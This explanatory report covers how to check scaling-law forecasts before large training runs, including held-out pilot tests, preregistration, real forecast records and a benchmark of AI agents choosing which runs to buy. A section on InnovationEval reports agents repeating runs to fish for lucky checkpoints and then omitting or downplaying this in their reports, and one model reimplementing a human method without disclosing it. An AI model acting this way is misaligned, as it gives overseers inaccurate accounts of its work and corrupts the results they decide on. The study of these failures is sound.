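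The forecaster's curve explains almost all the variation in the pilots' losses (R² above 0.9999), but this doesn't show that the forecast is accurate enough for the decision. Nearly all of that variation is the fall from 4.399 to 2.552 between the smallest and largest pilots, and any smooth falling curve will capture most of it. The decision depends on a difference of 0.024 nats at a scale where there are no data.

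A pure power law, with no irreducible loss, has an R² of 0.99 on the same seven pilot runs and predicts a loss of 1.44 for the target. A log-quadratic curve, which is a parabola fitted to the logarithms of loss and compute, has three coefficients, like the forecaster's equation. It fits the pilots slightly better and predicts 2.157. All three curves have an R² of at least 0.99, but their predictions for the target differ by as much as 0.7 nats.

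### Hide the largest pilots

The real test that takes the least compute is to remove the largest pilot runs, refit the curve to the rest, and predict the results of the removed runs. The reviewer should remove every run at the largest sizes, because removing runs at random leaves larger ones in the fit and so tests only interpolation.

In the example, the reviewer hides the two largest pilots and fits each equation to the five runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs.

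| Equation | Predicted loss at 3.2 × 10¹⁹ | Predicted loss at 10²⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Pure power law | 2.62 | 2.37 |
| Power law with a constant | 2.720 | 2.546 |
| Log-quadratic | 2.722 | 2.551 |
| Measured | 2.721 | 2.552 |

The pure power law misses the largest pilot by 0.18 nats, so the reviewer can reject it without training anything. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* found the same failure in real models, where a pure power law put the loss of a hidden 12-billion-parameter model 0.50 nats too low. Adding a third coefficient cut the average error on held-out models from about 22% to 6% in one set and 10% in another, but those errors are still far too large for most decisions.

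The forecaster's equation passes, with errors of 0.001 and 0.006 nats. With this much noise, an error of up to about 0.017 nats at 10²⁰ would be normal. The log-quadratic curve also passes, but its prediction at the target differs from the forecaster's by 0.14 nats. Hiding pilots tested only a tenfold extrapolation, not the thousandfold one the forecast needs.

The test also becomes less reliable with reuse. A forecaster who tries ten equations on the same hidden pilots and keeps the most accurate has in effect fitted the equation to those pilots. The reviewer should therefore ask how many equations the forecaster tried and ask to see every completed run, including any left out of the fit.

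### Refit it independently and ask for the range

Next, someone other than the forecaster should refit the curve from the table of runs, preferably with their own code. They should try several starting values to check whether the optimizer stopped early or settled on a poor fit, and several equations to see how much the forecast depends on the choice of equation rather than on the data.

That choice can greatly affect a forecast's accuracy. *Meta Models* (Li and Liu, 2026) compares several forecasts for Delphi, a set of models trained by the open research project Marin. Every method could use the same 81 small runs, and the paper scores the forecasts on seven larger ones. The additive law missed by 0.149 nats on average, while the Delphi team's own earlier forecast missed by 0.018.

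For the worked case, the refits give these predictions:

| Compute (FLOPs) | Power law with a constant | 95% range | Log-quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 2.296 | 2.285 to 2.307 | 2.314 |
| 10²² | 2.127 | 2.112 to 2.143 | 2.187 |
| 10²³ | 2.016 | 1.997 to 2.035 | 2.157 |

The range covers the fits consistent with the data, given seed noise, plus the noise in the new run. At 10²³ FLOPs it lies entirely below 2.04, so a reviewer who relied on it alone would approve the run. However, the range is valid only if the equation is right, and the log-quadratic forecast lies far outside the range.

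The log-quadratic forecast at 10²³ FLOPs isn't credible either, because the curve turns upward at about 7 × 10²² FLOPs, implying that extra compute beyond that point would make the model worse. Over shorter extrapolations, it is still a serious rival to the power law. In *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*, the two-variable version had an average error of 0.79% on 24 held-out models from Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, compared with 1.34% for a power law. The pilot runs can't show which curve is more accurate, so the developer has to train a model larger than the pilots.

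### Write the forecast down first

Before that, the developer should record the forecast somewhere that preserves the date and every later change. Otherwise it is easy to adjust the equation once results arrive and to remember the adjusted version as the forecast. The record needs more than a number:

- the predicted loss and range for each test run and for the target
- the held-out text and tokenizer, and which checkpoint counts as the result
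- the recipe, and what happens to the forecast if someone changes it partway through
- how many times the developer may retune or restart a test run
- the result that would stop the target run

Recorded forecasts often leave some details open. Marin's largest run so far is a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of which are used for each token. Li and Liu froze their own forecast for it on 25 August 2026, about five hours before the next evaluation, but they settled the scoring rules only after two results had come in. They disclose this, and describe their preregistration as a timestamp in version control, not an entry in an independent registry.

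Marin's official forecast for the same run has a different weakness. Open Athena, the nonprofit behind the project, planned to keep improving the model during training, so *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) calls the forecast a lower bound on performance. A much better result than predicted would count as a success, even though it would mean the curve was wrong or no longer described the run.

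In the worked case, the developer records the forecasts and ranges in the table above. It also commits to stopping if either test run's loss falls outside its range, and allows one repeat after retuning.

### Train at intermediate scales

The developer now trains test runs at 10²¹ and 10²² FLOPs, which are 1% and 10% of the target run's compute. The test runs should use the target run's recipe, including its ratio of tokens to parameters, learning rate schedule and rules for choosing hyperparameters.

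At 10²¹ FLOPs, ten times the compute of the largest pilot, the measured loss is 2.299. The forecast was 2.296, so it passes easily. One rival, the log-quadratic curve, was 0.015 too high, which weakens the case for it. After these results, the developer might be tempted to save the other 10% and start the target run.

At 10²² FLOPs, the loss is 2.168, above both the forecast of 2.127 and the top of the forecast range, 2.143. The miss of 0.041 nats is more than 13 times the seed noise. According to the forecaster's curve, a run with about half the compute should have reached the same loss.

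The reviewer should not approve the target run. If the irreducible loss is 1.80 and the excess loss keeps falling at the rate seen between the two test runs, the target run will reach a loss of about 2.07, which is worse than the developer's existing model. Reaching 2.04 would take about 2.5 times the planned compute. Stopping here uses 11% of the target's compute budget and saves the rest.

The developer can then look for the cause. The learning rate rule may not have carried over to the larger model, the run may have started to repeat data, or the curve may really have changed slope. A run at 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs uses about 3% of the target's compute and would help show whether the loss drifts away from the curve gradually. The one permitted repeat at 10²² uses another 10%. If better settings bring its loss back inside the original range, the developer can keep the forecast, provided they can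 choose the target's settings in the same way. Otherwise, they need a new forecast. Refitting the curve to include the failed result will improve the fit, but the developer still needs to test the new curve on a run that wasn't used to fit it.

### Why ten times is not a thousand times

The test at 10²¹ FLOPs was weak because competing curves were still close together at that scale. The two in the example differ by 0.018 nats at 10²¹ FLOPs, 0.060 at 10²² and 0.140 at 10²³, so a forecast that misses slightly at 10²¹ could miss by much more at 10²³. Some causes of failure, such as a shortage of fresh data, also have no effect until a run is large enough, so smaller tests can't detect them.

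Li and Liu's results on Delphi show this happening with real models. They corrected the additive law's forecasts with TabPFN, a model pretrained to make predictions from tables of numbers. The average error was 0.005 nats at about 3 times the compute of the largest pilot, 0.006 at about 33 times, and 0.032 at 333 times. The first two results gave no reason to expect the fivefold jump at the third.

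Intermediate runs also uncover problems that loss curves would not predict. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) describes training without a penalty that keeps the output layer's scores small. The loss diverged, but only in models trained on an unusually large amount of data for their size. In another test, a new way of training the token embeddings looked fine at the planned learning rate, with the largest gradient spike about 6 times the median. Raising the embeddings' learning rate by a factor of 1.2 produced spikes of 60 times the median, and a factor of 1.4 produced spikes of 700 times the median. A test run that works at one setting may be close to failing, so a few nearby settings are worth trying at a scale where that takes little compute.

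Before the 535-billion-parameter run, Marin had trained two other mixture-of-experts models with about 10²³ and 1.2 × 10²³ FLOPs. The large run took roughly 2.5 × 10²⁴, so the earlier two together used about 9% as much compute, close to the share in the worked case. Both were useful models in their own right, so the extra compute spent on staging was less than that figure suggests. Dial treated their stability as evidence about the large run, which Marin would have lost by switching to a very different architecture.

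The developer can keep checking the forecast after the target run starts, since stopping early can still save most of the compute. But the early part of the loss curve doesn't always improve the forecast. When Li and Liu added the first 20% of each large Delphi run to their data, the average error for the rest of the run fell by 56%, though the forecasts improved for only four of the seven runs.

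### How real forecasts turned out

The best-known early success is OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's final loss. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted the model's loss on OpenAI's internal code from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It said it made the prediction shortly after training began, without using any of the run's results. OpenAI published a graph showing close agreement between the predicted and actual loss but kept the model's size and compute secret, so outsiders could not check the work.

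Marin's forecasts are much easier to check. Held and the Marin community fitted a scaling law to Delphi models trained with up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, then preregistered a forecast of the final loss for a 10²³-FLOP run with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens. The forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss, according to marin-community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the description published with one of the smaller models. Under Besiroglu and colleagues' re-estimated scaling law, which gives a loss of 2.03 at 10²³ FLOPs, a 0.2% error in loss corresponds to about an 11% difference in compute.

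This is an impressive result at over 300 times the range of the pilots, but it doesn't mean that the pilot data were enough to determine the answer. Delphi is one of the four ladders on which Mlodozeniec and Frei found competing fits that differed on compute by a factor of at least 14. The Delphi team's average error over all seven larger runs was also 0.018 nats, several times its error on the largest.

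Marin preregistered a loss of 2.252 for the first of the two mixture-of-experts models, which has 129 billion parameters (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). The final loss was lower than predicted but within 1% of the forecast (Hall, 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*), which puts it between about 2.23 and 2.25. A 1% error is much worse than a 0.2% error, because under the re-estimated law, lowering the loss by 1% at 10²³ FLOPs takes about 75% more compute.

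The forecast for the 535-billion-parameter run was less accurate early in training. Li and Liu compared it with 14 evaluations from the first 14.6% of training, and the official law was off by 0.058 nats on average. Their own forecast, which used data from the first 3.8% of the run, was off by 0.022. All 14 results fell inside its 90% range, but the range was very wide. For the end of training it was 1.850 to 2.455, and the upper end was above the loss of 2.25 that the run had already reached by the last evaluation they scored. The run finished on 5 November 2026 after several planned and unplanned changes, including an update to the data mixture, so its final loss isn't a clean test of a law fitted to the original recipe.

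Two other cases involve smaller models. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law to particle-physics models trained with up to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, then trained five more. The law's predictions of their losses were off by 0.26% on average and 0.66% at worst. The OpenEuroLLM laws predict hyperparameters. For their 1.7-billion-parameter model, Ajroldi and colleagues found smaller errors when they compared the predictions with the minimum of a smoothed loss surface instead of the best run in the search. On that measure, the learning rate was off by 28% and the batch size by 10% on average, and all the results fell inside the 95% ranges.

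| Target | Distance from the pilots | Forecast compared with result | When recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | At least 10,000 times the compute | Close on a published graph | Shortly after the start, by OpenAI's account |
| Delphi, 25 billion parameters | Over 300 times the compute | Within 0.2% | Before the run |
| Marin, 129 billion parameters | Not given in the launch note | 2.252 predicted, about 2.23 to 2.25 measured | Before the run |
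| Marin, 535 billion parameters | About 300 times the compute | Off by 0.058 nats early in training | Publicly, by the first 4% of training |
| Five particle-physics models | Beyond the fitted budgets | Off by 0.26% on average | Law fitted before the runs |
| OpenEuroLLM, 1.7 billion parameters | 1.7 times the parameters | Learning rate off by 28%, batch size by 10% | Held out from the fit |

This record probably makes forecasting look easier than it is. A developer whose forecast fails has little reason to publish it, and a forecast that nobody recorded can disappear without anyone noticing. If ten teams make unbiased forecasts with a standard error of 2%, there is a 56% chance that at least one will land within 0.2% of the actual result, and that team is the most likely to publish.

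The documented cases are also unusually favorable. Three of the six come from one project, which publishes its forecasts in advance and, for the largest run, chose an architecture it expected to scale predictably. A developer trying a new architecture, optimizer and data mixture all at once should expect larger errors. The fairest evidence would be a public list of every forecast made before a large run, including those for runs that failed or never finished.

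## How AI agents perform

The most direct test of agents on this task is SLDBench v2, which Meng and colleagues released in October 2026. Agents predict the results of hidden larger runs, first using the results of every smaller run, then using only the results they choose to spend their budget on. They did fairly well with all the data. When they had to choose which results to get, almost a third of their attempts either produced no score or did no better than guessing the average hidden result.

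Earlier tests covered less of the job. RE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark of seven research-engineering problems, included one scaling-law experiment. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that RE-Bench was designed to compare agents with human experts under time limits. But the agents available in 2024 were far weaker than today's. The original SLDBench, by Lin and colleagues, gave agents all the data in eight scenarios. Lin and colleagues' own agent, SLDAgent, searched for an equation and a fitting method together, and extrapolated better than established human-derived laws on those tasks.

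### What the agents had to do

Meng and colleagues built 30 tasks from public training records. In each task, the agent can buy the results of smaller runs from a price list and must predict the results of larger, hidden runs. The median hidden run costs between 1.9 and 218 times as much as the median listed run, depending on the task, and the typical ratio is 7.4.

Each task comes in two versions. In the passive version, the agent starts with the results of every run on the list. In the active version, it sees only each run's settings and price, which is usually its training compute. The agent then works as follows:

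1. It buys a first batch of runs and sees their results.
2. It fits an equation, then decides whether to buy more runs and which ones.
3. When it stops, it submits a program that predicts the result of any run from its settings.
4. A separate program checks the record of purchases and scores the predictions on the hidden runs.

Many tasks group the runs, for example by architecture. The agent must use one functional form for all groups, but the coefficients can differ between them.

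Meng and colleagues tested eight agents, each consisting of a language model and a program that lets it run commands. Each agent attempted each version of every task three times, for 720 attempts per version. The agents had an hour for each attempt and no internet access.

The active version had no spending limit, and spending didn't reduce the score. The instructions said only that the results would report spending alongside accuracy. An agent could therefore have bought every run on the list and had the same data as in the passive version. The active version tests whether an agent can choose the right runs and tell when it has enough evidence.

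### What the score means

The score is R², which compares the agent's errors with those of a very simple forecast:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is a hidden run's measured result, ŷ is the agent's prediction and ȳ is the average of all the hidden results. As in the tests of SL², a score of 1 means a perfect forecast and 0 means one no better than predicting ȳ for every run, but here negative scores have no lower limit.

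R² is easier to interpret when converted to a typical error. The root-mean-square error equals √(1 − R²) times the standard deviation of the hidden results.

| R² | Typical error, relative to the standard deviation of the hidden results |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.32 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.57 | 0.66 |
| 0.24 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 1.00 |
| −10.8 | 3.4 |
| −83.3 | 9.2 |

The same error can therefore produce very different R² scores on different tasks. If the hidden losses have a standard deviation of 0.10 nats, a typical error of 0.02 nats gives an R² of 0.96. If their standard deviation is 0.02 nats, the same error gives an R² of 0. R² alone doesn't show whether a forecast is accurate enough for a decision about compute.

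### Results

The table gives each system's median R² in the two versions. An attempt counts as failed if it has no score or an R² of 0 or less. The last column gives the median share of the whole list's cost that the system spent in the active version.

| System | Median R², all data | Median R², buying runs | Failed, all data | Failed, buying runs | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.751 | 0.570 | 3% | 22% | 4.0% |
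| Kimi K3 | 0.742 | 0.555 | 17% | 33% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.728 | 0.540 | 13% | 21% | 21.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.728 | 0.514 | 14% | 29% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 0.746 | 0.398 | 8% | 34% | 5.4% |
| Hy4-Preview | 0.737 | 0.350 | 6% | 40% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.753 | 0.255 | 14% | 38% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.723 | 0.235 | 16% | 36% | 17.6% |

The eight systems performed almost the same when they were given all the data. When they had to buy runs, their medians ranged from 0.235 to 0.570, and a system's performance with the data supplied was a poor predictor of its performance when buying runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest median with the data supplied but the second lowest when it had to choose. A developer therefore can't judge how well an agent plans pilot runs from how well it fits curves to finished ones.

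In the active version, where agents collected their own data, the typical error was 1.2 to 2.2 times as large as when they had all the data, depending on the system. Across all systems, the share of failed attempts rose from 11.4% to 31.7%, though 46.4% of attempts still scored above 0.5, down from 72.2%. Only 19.3% of attempts scored above 0.9 even with all the data, and this fell to 8.2% in the active version.

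Systems often succeeded on one attempt at a task and failed on another. Depending on the system, the three attempts included both positive and negative scores on 20% to 47% of tasks. On a third of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's largest squared error was more than ten times its smallest. Because of this variation, small differences between neighboring systems in the table mean little.

Taking the best of three attempts at each task raises DeepSeek V4 Pro's median in the active version from 0.540 to 0.758, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 0.514 to 0.744. So these agents can often choose adequate runs and find a good equation, but not on every attempt. A developer can't pick the best attempt before a real target run, because identifying it requires that run's result.

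The developer can still ask for several independent forecasts and compare them. If they disagree widely, at least one is badly wrong. This takes little compute if the agents mostly choose low-compute runs, since three attempts at Claude Opus 5.5's median compute use would take at most 12% of the full amount. Agreement is weaker evidence, because repeated attempts by one model may share a mistake.

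### Why buying runs made forecasts worse

The losses seem to have come from missing data rather than from the purchasing process itself. In 67 attempts, an agent bought every run on the list, which gave it the same data as in the passive version. Compared with the matching passive attempts, 39% of these scored more than 0.01 higher, 30% scored more than 0.01 lower, and the rest were within 0.01. The comparison is imperfect because the agents themselves chose whether to buy everything.

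Most agents preferred cheap runs. Hy4-Preview typically bought 40% of the runs on a list for 3.4% of the total cost. Every system tended to start with runs in the cheaper half of each group's price range and buy more expensive ones later. This order is sensible, but many agents stopped before buying the runs they needed.

Systems with higher median spending generally had a smaller rise in failures (rank correlation −0.83). Spending doesn't fully explain performance, since Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash had almost the same median cost but median scores of 0.555 and 0.235. DeepSeek V4 Flash's spending was often extreme, at less than 1% of the full cost in 22% of its attempts and more than 90% in 28%.

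Claude Opus 5.5 got the best median score at a median cost of only 4%. It bought a smaller share of the available runs than any other system, but the runs in its last batch were typically from higher in each group's price range. This fits the earlier point that a few widely spaced runs can be more useful than many small ones, but with only eight systems, it could be a coincidence.

Low-compute runs also left gaps in coverage. In 10.7% of active attempts, the agent got no results from at least one group. In another 16.7%, it had results from every group but too little variation to separate the effects of all the settings, as happens when every pilot run uses the same ratio of tokens to parameters. Even Claude Opus 5.5 had one of these two problems in 47% of its attempts, compared with 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Incomplete coverage therefore risks a bad forecast but doesn't always lead to one.

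### An exponent the agent never tested

One of the worst forecasts came from a computer vision task. DeepSeek V4 Pro had to predict how well models would divide images into labeled regions after training on more data. The target was an error between 0 and 1. The runs fell into 22 groups, one for each combination of 11 architectures and two training objectives. The 173 listed runs each used at most 640 million training samples, while the hidden runs used up to 3.07 billion.

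The agent bought 78 runs for 4.4% of the full cost. In four inexpensive groups, it bought all eight available runs, which showed it the shape of the curve. In 14 other groups, it bought only two runs each, at 1.28 million and 3.07 million samples. It then submitted this equation:

error = E + A/D^0.05

Each group had its own E and A, but all 22 shared the exponent of 0.05.

With the exponent fixed, two runs are exactly enough to calculate E and A. The curve passes through both points whatever the exponent is, so a perfect fit gives no evidence that 0.05 is right. But the exponent strongly affects the forecast. With an exponent of 0.05, the predicted fall in error between 3.07 million and 3.07 billion samples is 6.5 times the fall measured between the two small runs, compared with 2.9 times for an exponent of 0.3. Any noise in the measured fall is multiplied by the same factor.

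The forecast scored −10.8. The 14 groups with two runs each accounted for 96% of the squared error, and the worst of them had a typical error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the four groups where the agent had bought every run, the typical error was between 0.02 and 0.06.

Sharing an exponent between groups can save a lot of compute if the groups scale alike. The agent's mistake was to assume they did without testing it. A few larger runs in the sparsely sampled groups would have shown whether the exponent applied there.

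### Batch sizes the agent never saw

Hy4-Preview failed in a simpler way on a task to predict training loss on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, using runs with 15 combinations of batch size and learning rate. It selected 51 results, 30 of them at a batch size of 2. It selected none with a learning rate of 0.0001 and a batch size of 64 or 128, although both combinations were available and appeared in the hidden runs.

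This forecast scored −83.3, so its typical error was about nine times the standard deviation of the hidden losses. The agent's data didn't show how the learning rate and batch size interacted in those two cases, and its equation estimated their combined effect poorly.

Two of the other 23 attempts at this task also had no results for a combination that appeared in the hidden runs. A second Hy4-Preview attempt scored −2.4, and a Kimi K3 attempt scored −10.6 even though it had 135 results, more than twice as many as the worst attempt.

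The agent could easily have found this kind of gap before fitting anything by comparing the combinations it had run with those on the list, which it had from the start. A person reviewing the forecast could make the same comparison in a few minutes. The untested exponent is harder to catch, because the reviewer has to notice that the equation relies on an assumption about the 14 groups that two runs per group can't confirm.

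### Agents compared with a fixed equation

The agents look better when compared with a standard equation. Meng and colleagues fitted a version of the additive law, with separate coefficients for each group, to every run on each list, and its median R² was 0.455. Given the same data, all eight systems scored 0.27 to 0.30 higher. The four best systems also beat the equation in the active version, with medians of 0.514 to 0.570, although they typically bought only 4% to 35% of the data, measured by cost.

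However, the choice of tasks favors the agents. Meng and colleagues kept a task only if this fixed equation scored 0.8 or less on it, which removed the tasks where the equation worked best. Agents could choose other equations, which gave them an advantage on the remaining tasks. The comparison shows that agents can adapt when a standard equation fits poorly, but it doesn't show that they would beat the equation on ordinary tasks.

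It also doesn't show that agents choose runs efficiently, because they chose the equation as well. Meng and colleagues studied the choice of runs separately by fitting the fixed equation to runs selected by four simple rules. The table gives the median R² for each rule when its runs were limited to 2%, 10% or 50% of the full cost.

| Rule for choosing runs | 2% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest first | −0.811 | 0.065 | 0.272 |
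| Random | −0.082 | 0.085 | 0.360 |
| Cheapest in each group | −1.456 | −0.044 | 0.138 |
| Spread across each group's prices | −0.005 | 0.027 | 0.323 |

Covering every group with its cheapest runs was the worst rule at all three budgets. The last rule keeps the same group order but takes the cheapest run, then the most expensive, then one from the middle, and so on. At a 2% budget, this raised the median from −1.456 to −0.005. The small runs in a group are too similar to show how results change with scale, which is also why DeepSeek V4 Pro did so badly with two small runs per group.

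Spreading purchases across prices did no better than choosing at random with budgets of 10% and 50%, so it isn't a complete strategy. The comparison also omits stronger methods that don't use agents, such as SL², which chooses runs for an equation supplied in advance. So the results don't show whether an agent buys better data than a good algorithm would.

### What the test leaves out

The scores probably understate how well agents would do on ordinary forecasts of pretraining loss, because the tasks are deliberately hard. Half of the 60 sets of records suitable for the active version were too easy to include. Twelve of the remaining 30 tasks come from a single source and require predicting scores on individual benchmarks, such as BoolQ or a test on Swahili proverbs. Lourie, Hu and Cho found that such scores are often much less regular than loss.

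In other ways, the test is easier than the real job. The agents bought results from completed runs, so they didn't have to tune small models, fix training failures or recognize a run with bad settings. The hidden results also come from public records, and some of the agents' underlying models may have been trained on them. Most of the extrapolations were probably shorter than the 300-fold jump in Marin's Delphi forecast, though the agents sometimes made them longer by buying only small runs. In the vision task, some predictions extended to 1,000 times as much data as in the largest run the agent had bought for that group.

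Replaying old runs also limits skilled agents, because they can't propose an experiment that nobody ran. The recorded compute is approximate too. If an agent requests several checkpoints from one training run, the test may count the same early training each time.

Meng and colleagues didn't give the tasks to human researchers, so it is unclear whether an experienced person would beat the best agent's 0.570 in an hour. The agents also had to submit a single prediction for each hidden run, so the test doesn't measure whether they would have recognized their worst forecasts as unreliable. That matters to a developer almost as much as average accuracy.

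The eight systems also don't include the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra. Better models may make fewer of these mistakes. But all eight systems did about equally well at fitting supplied data, so getting better at fitting wouldn't necessarily make a model better at choosing runs.

A test with new training runs would remove some of these limits but cost far more. OpenRSI, an early-stage benchmark project, has a sample pretraining task based on Marin's work, with models of 550 million to 2.545 billion parameters. Each attempt uses 18,432 H100 GPU-hours, which cost about $37,000 at $2 an hour. The project scores agents on how much they improve on a human training recipe, which is a different skill from predicting the result of a larger run.

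### Inventing a training method

Other recent studies of AI agents cover more of the research process but don't measure how well agents forecast the results of large training runs from small experiments. They are still useful because an agent that runs or reports its experiments badly can get the forecast wrong.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the results of InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a new way of improving a model after pretraining. The new method had to match the gain from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-devised method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. The first two models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen the paper that introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and no internet access.

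GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, while Claude Fable 5's technique failed to improve performance. On a more generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35%, but its method slowed training considerably, and the model appeared to have copied existing techniques. Newer models that had probably seen the human method in their training data also failed to match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly reimplementing the method without disclosing it. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to implement it but gave up after several disappointing experiments.

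The agents' reports are more relevant to forecasting than the size of their gains. The first two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest results. Both acknowledged in their working notes that this would inflate their scores. Claude Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only briefly in its report, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its report.

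The earlier example with three pilot runs can be used to estimate how much the same behavior would bias a scaling forecast. Suppose seed noise is 0.0027 nats and an agent repeats the largest pilot run five times but reports only the lowest loss. That loss would be about 0.003 nats too low on average, which would make the forecast for the target run about 0.002 nats too low. An error of that size is small enough to ignore in most budget decisions. But if the agent were comparing two methods and did this for only one, that method would get a false advantage of about 0.003 nats, roughly three quarters the size of the 0.004-nat gain that took at least eight runs to measure properly.

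Leaving out inconvenient runs could do more damage, because an agent that dropped a disappointing large pilot might remove the only evidence that the curve was flattening. InnovationEval didn't test this, but its results are a good reason to check an agent's report against an automatic log of every run it started.

### Answering open research questions

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents even less structure. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers, one about personas and the other about TabPFN, the model that Li and Liu used to correct scaling forecasts. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional GPU credits to answer each question and write a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

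The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. This didn't test scale-up forecasting, because the agents chose their own hypotheses and experiments and nobody asked them to predict the result of a larger training run.

However, some of the failures resemble those in SLDBench v2. The agents proposed promising ideas, dismissed them after tests on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets, and presented the weak negative results as real findings. Both also finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, even though the instructions encouraged them to use it. In both studies, agents often stopped before testing a doubtful conclusion, although they had the resources to do so.

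The agents also found it hard to change course. Both abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours, and neither made a fundamental change after that. When automated reviewers criticized the work, the agents mostly added caveats instead of designing better experiments. Meng and colleagues suspect something similar happens when agents buy training runs, because a misleading first batch could lead an agent to the wrong equation and influence every later purchase.

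Two papers are too few to show how often these problems occur. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw nearly all of the same problems, so the problems probably weren't caused by one model or one set of tools.

Agents may improve faster at forecasting than at open-ended research. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) expect rapid progress on tasks where success is easy to verify. Scaling forecasts are easy to score once the larger run is complete, and old training records contain many such runs. AI developers could use these records to train agents to choose experiments, much as Meng and colleagues used such records to test agents. Developers would still need to check that the skill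 carries over to new architectures and larger runs.

### Everyday research work

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often agents complete its researchers' tasks without human intervention. From August 1 to October 18, 2026, agents succeeded in an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

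Success also depended on how long the work would take a person.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Better models may explain only part of the improvement in success rate, because researchers may also have learned which tasks agents do well and given them more of those.

Monitoring a run is the closest of these tasks to checking a forecast. An agent may notice that the loss has jumped or a machine has failed. But a run can proceed without such problems and still end with a higher loss than predicted, so success at monitoring doesn't show that an agent can make a good forecast or recognize a bad one.

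OpenAI's method of measuring success would also make forecasts hard to include. OpenAI said in its September 2026 report that it used an AI system to judge whether tasks had succeeded and excluded those with uncertain outcomes. Whether a forecast for a large run is right can't be known until the run ends, which may be months later. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison of task lengths, but any measure that needs an answer soon after the agent finishes would have the same problem.

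In interviews for the November report, OpenAI's researchers criticized the agents' judgment and complained about low-quality output, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). They also said that agents had helped produce key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. Agents can therefore contribute to the design of a large run even where researchers don't trust them to decide which results deserve more compute.

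## What wrong forecasts do to compute and safety decisions

A developer can use the same forecast to decide whether a large run is worth its compute and how strong the new model's safeguards need to be. If the model turns out worse than forecast, the developer has wasted compute, while a model that turns out better may have abilities that its safeguards can't handle.

### One forecast for two decisions

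In the earlier example of a 10²³-FLOP run, the forecast loss was 2.016, and the run was worth doing only if its loss was below an existing model's 2.04. Suppose the forecast has a standard error of 0.03 nats, which includes some allowance for the equation being wrong. The new model then has a 21% chance of being no better than the old one.

Suppose also that the model's accuracy on a dangerous task follows the steep curve used earlier, which passes 50% at a loss of 2. At the forecast loss, accuracy would be 35%. But the loss has a 10% chance of being 1.978 or lower, which would mean an accuracy of at least 71%. Capability forecasts are less reliable than loss forecasts, so the true range is wider.

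The developer should therefore prepare safeguards for a more capable model than it expects. How much more capable depends on how much worse it is to prepare too little than too much. If each point of accuracy beyond what the developer prepared for is nine times as harmful as each point of needless preparation, the best plan is to prepare for an accuracy that the model has a 10% chance of exceeding, which is 71% here.

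Scaling the wrong method also wastes compute, as in the earlier example of two curves that cross.

If a forecast is too pessimistic, the developer may cancel a run that would have succeeded. This mistake is hard to discover because a cancelled run produces no result to compare with the forecast. A developer that checks only the runs it completes will find its overoptimistic forecasts but miss many of the pessimistic ones.

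### Why the winning idea disappoints

Agents can test many ideas and recommend the one with the best forecast. Even if the forecasts are unbiased, the winning forecast is too optimistic on average, because an idea is more likely to come first when its forecast error happens to be favorable.

For example, suppose the true effects of a set of ideas average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.005 nats, and each forecast has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.010 nats. The table shows the average result of picking the idea with the best forecast.

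| Ideas tested | Winner's forecast reduction in loss | Winner's true reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.013 | 0.003 |
| 20 | 0.021 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 0.028 | 0.006 |

Testing more ideas finds better ones, but the forecast gain is always five times the true gain. At 10²³ FLOPs under the re-estimated law, the best of 20 ideas would appear to be worth 78% more compute but would really be worth about 12% more.

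The developer can correct for this by shrinking the forecast. The true gains have a variance of 0.005² and the forecasts have a variance of 0.005² + 0.010², so on average only a fifth of any forecast gain is real. To make the correction, the developer has to know how noisy its forecasts are and how many ideas the agent tried, including those it dropped.

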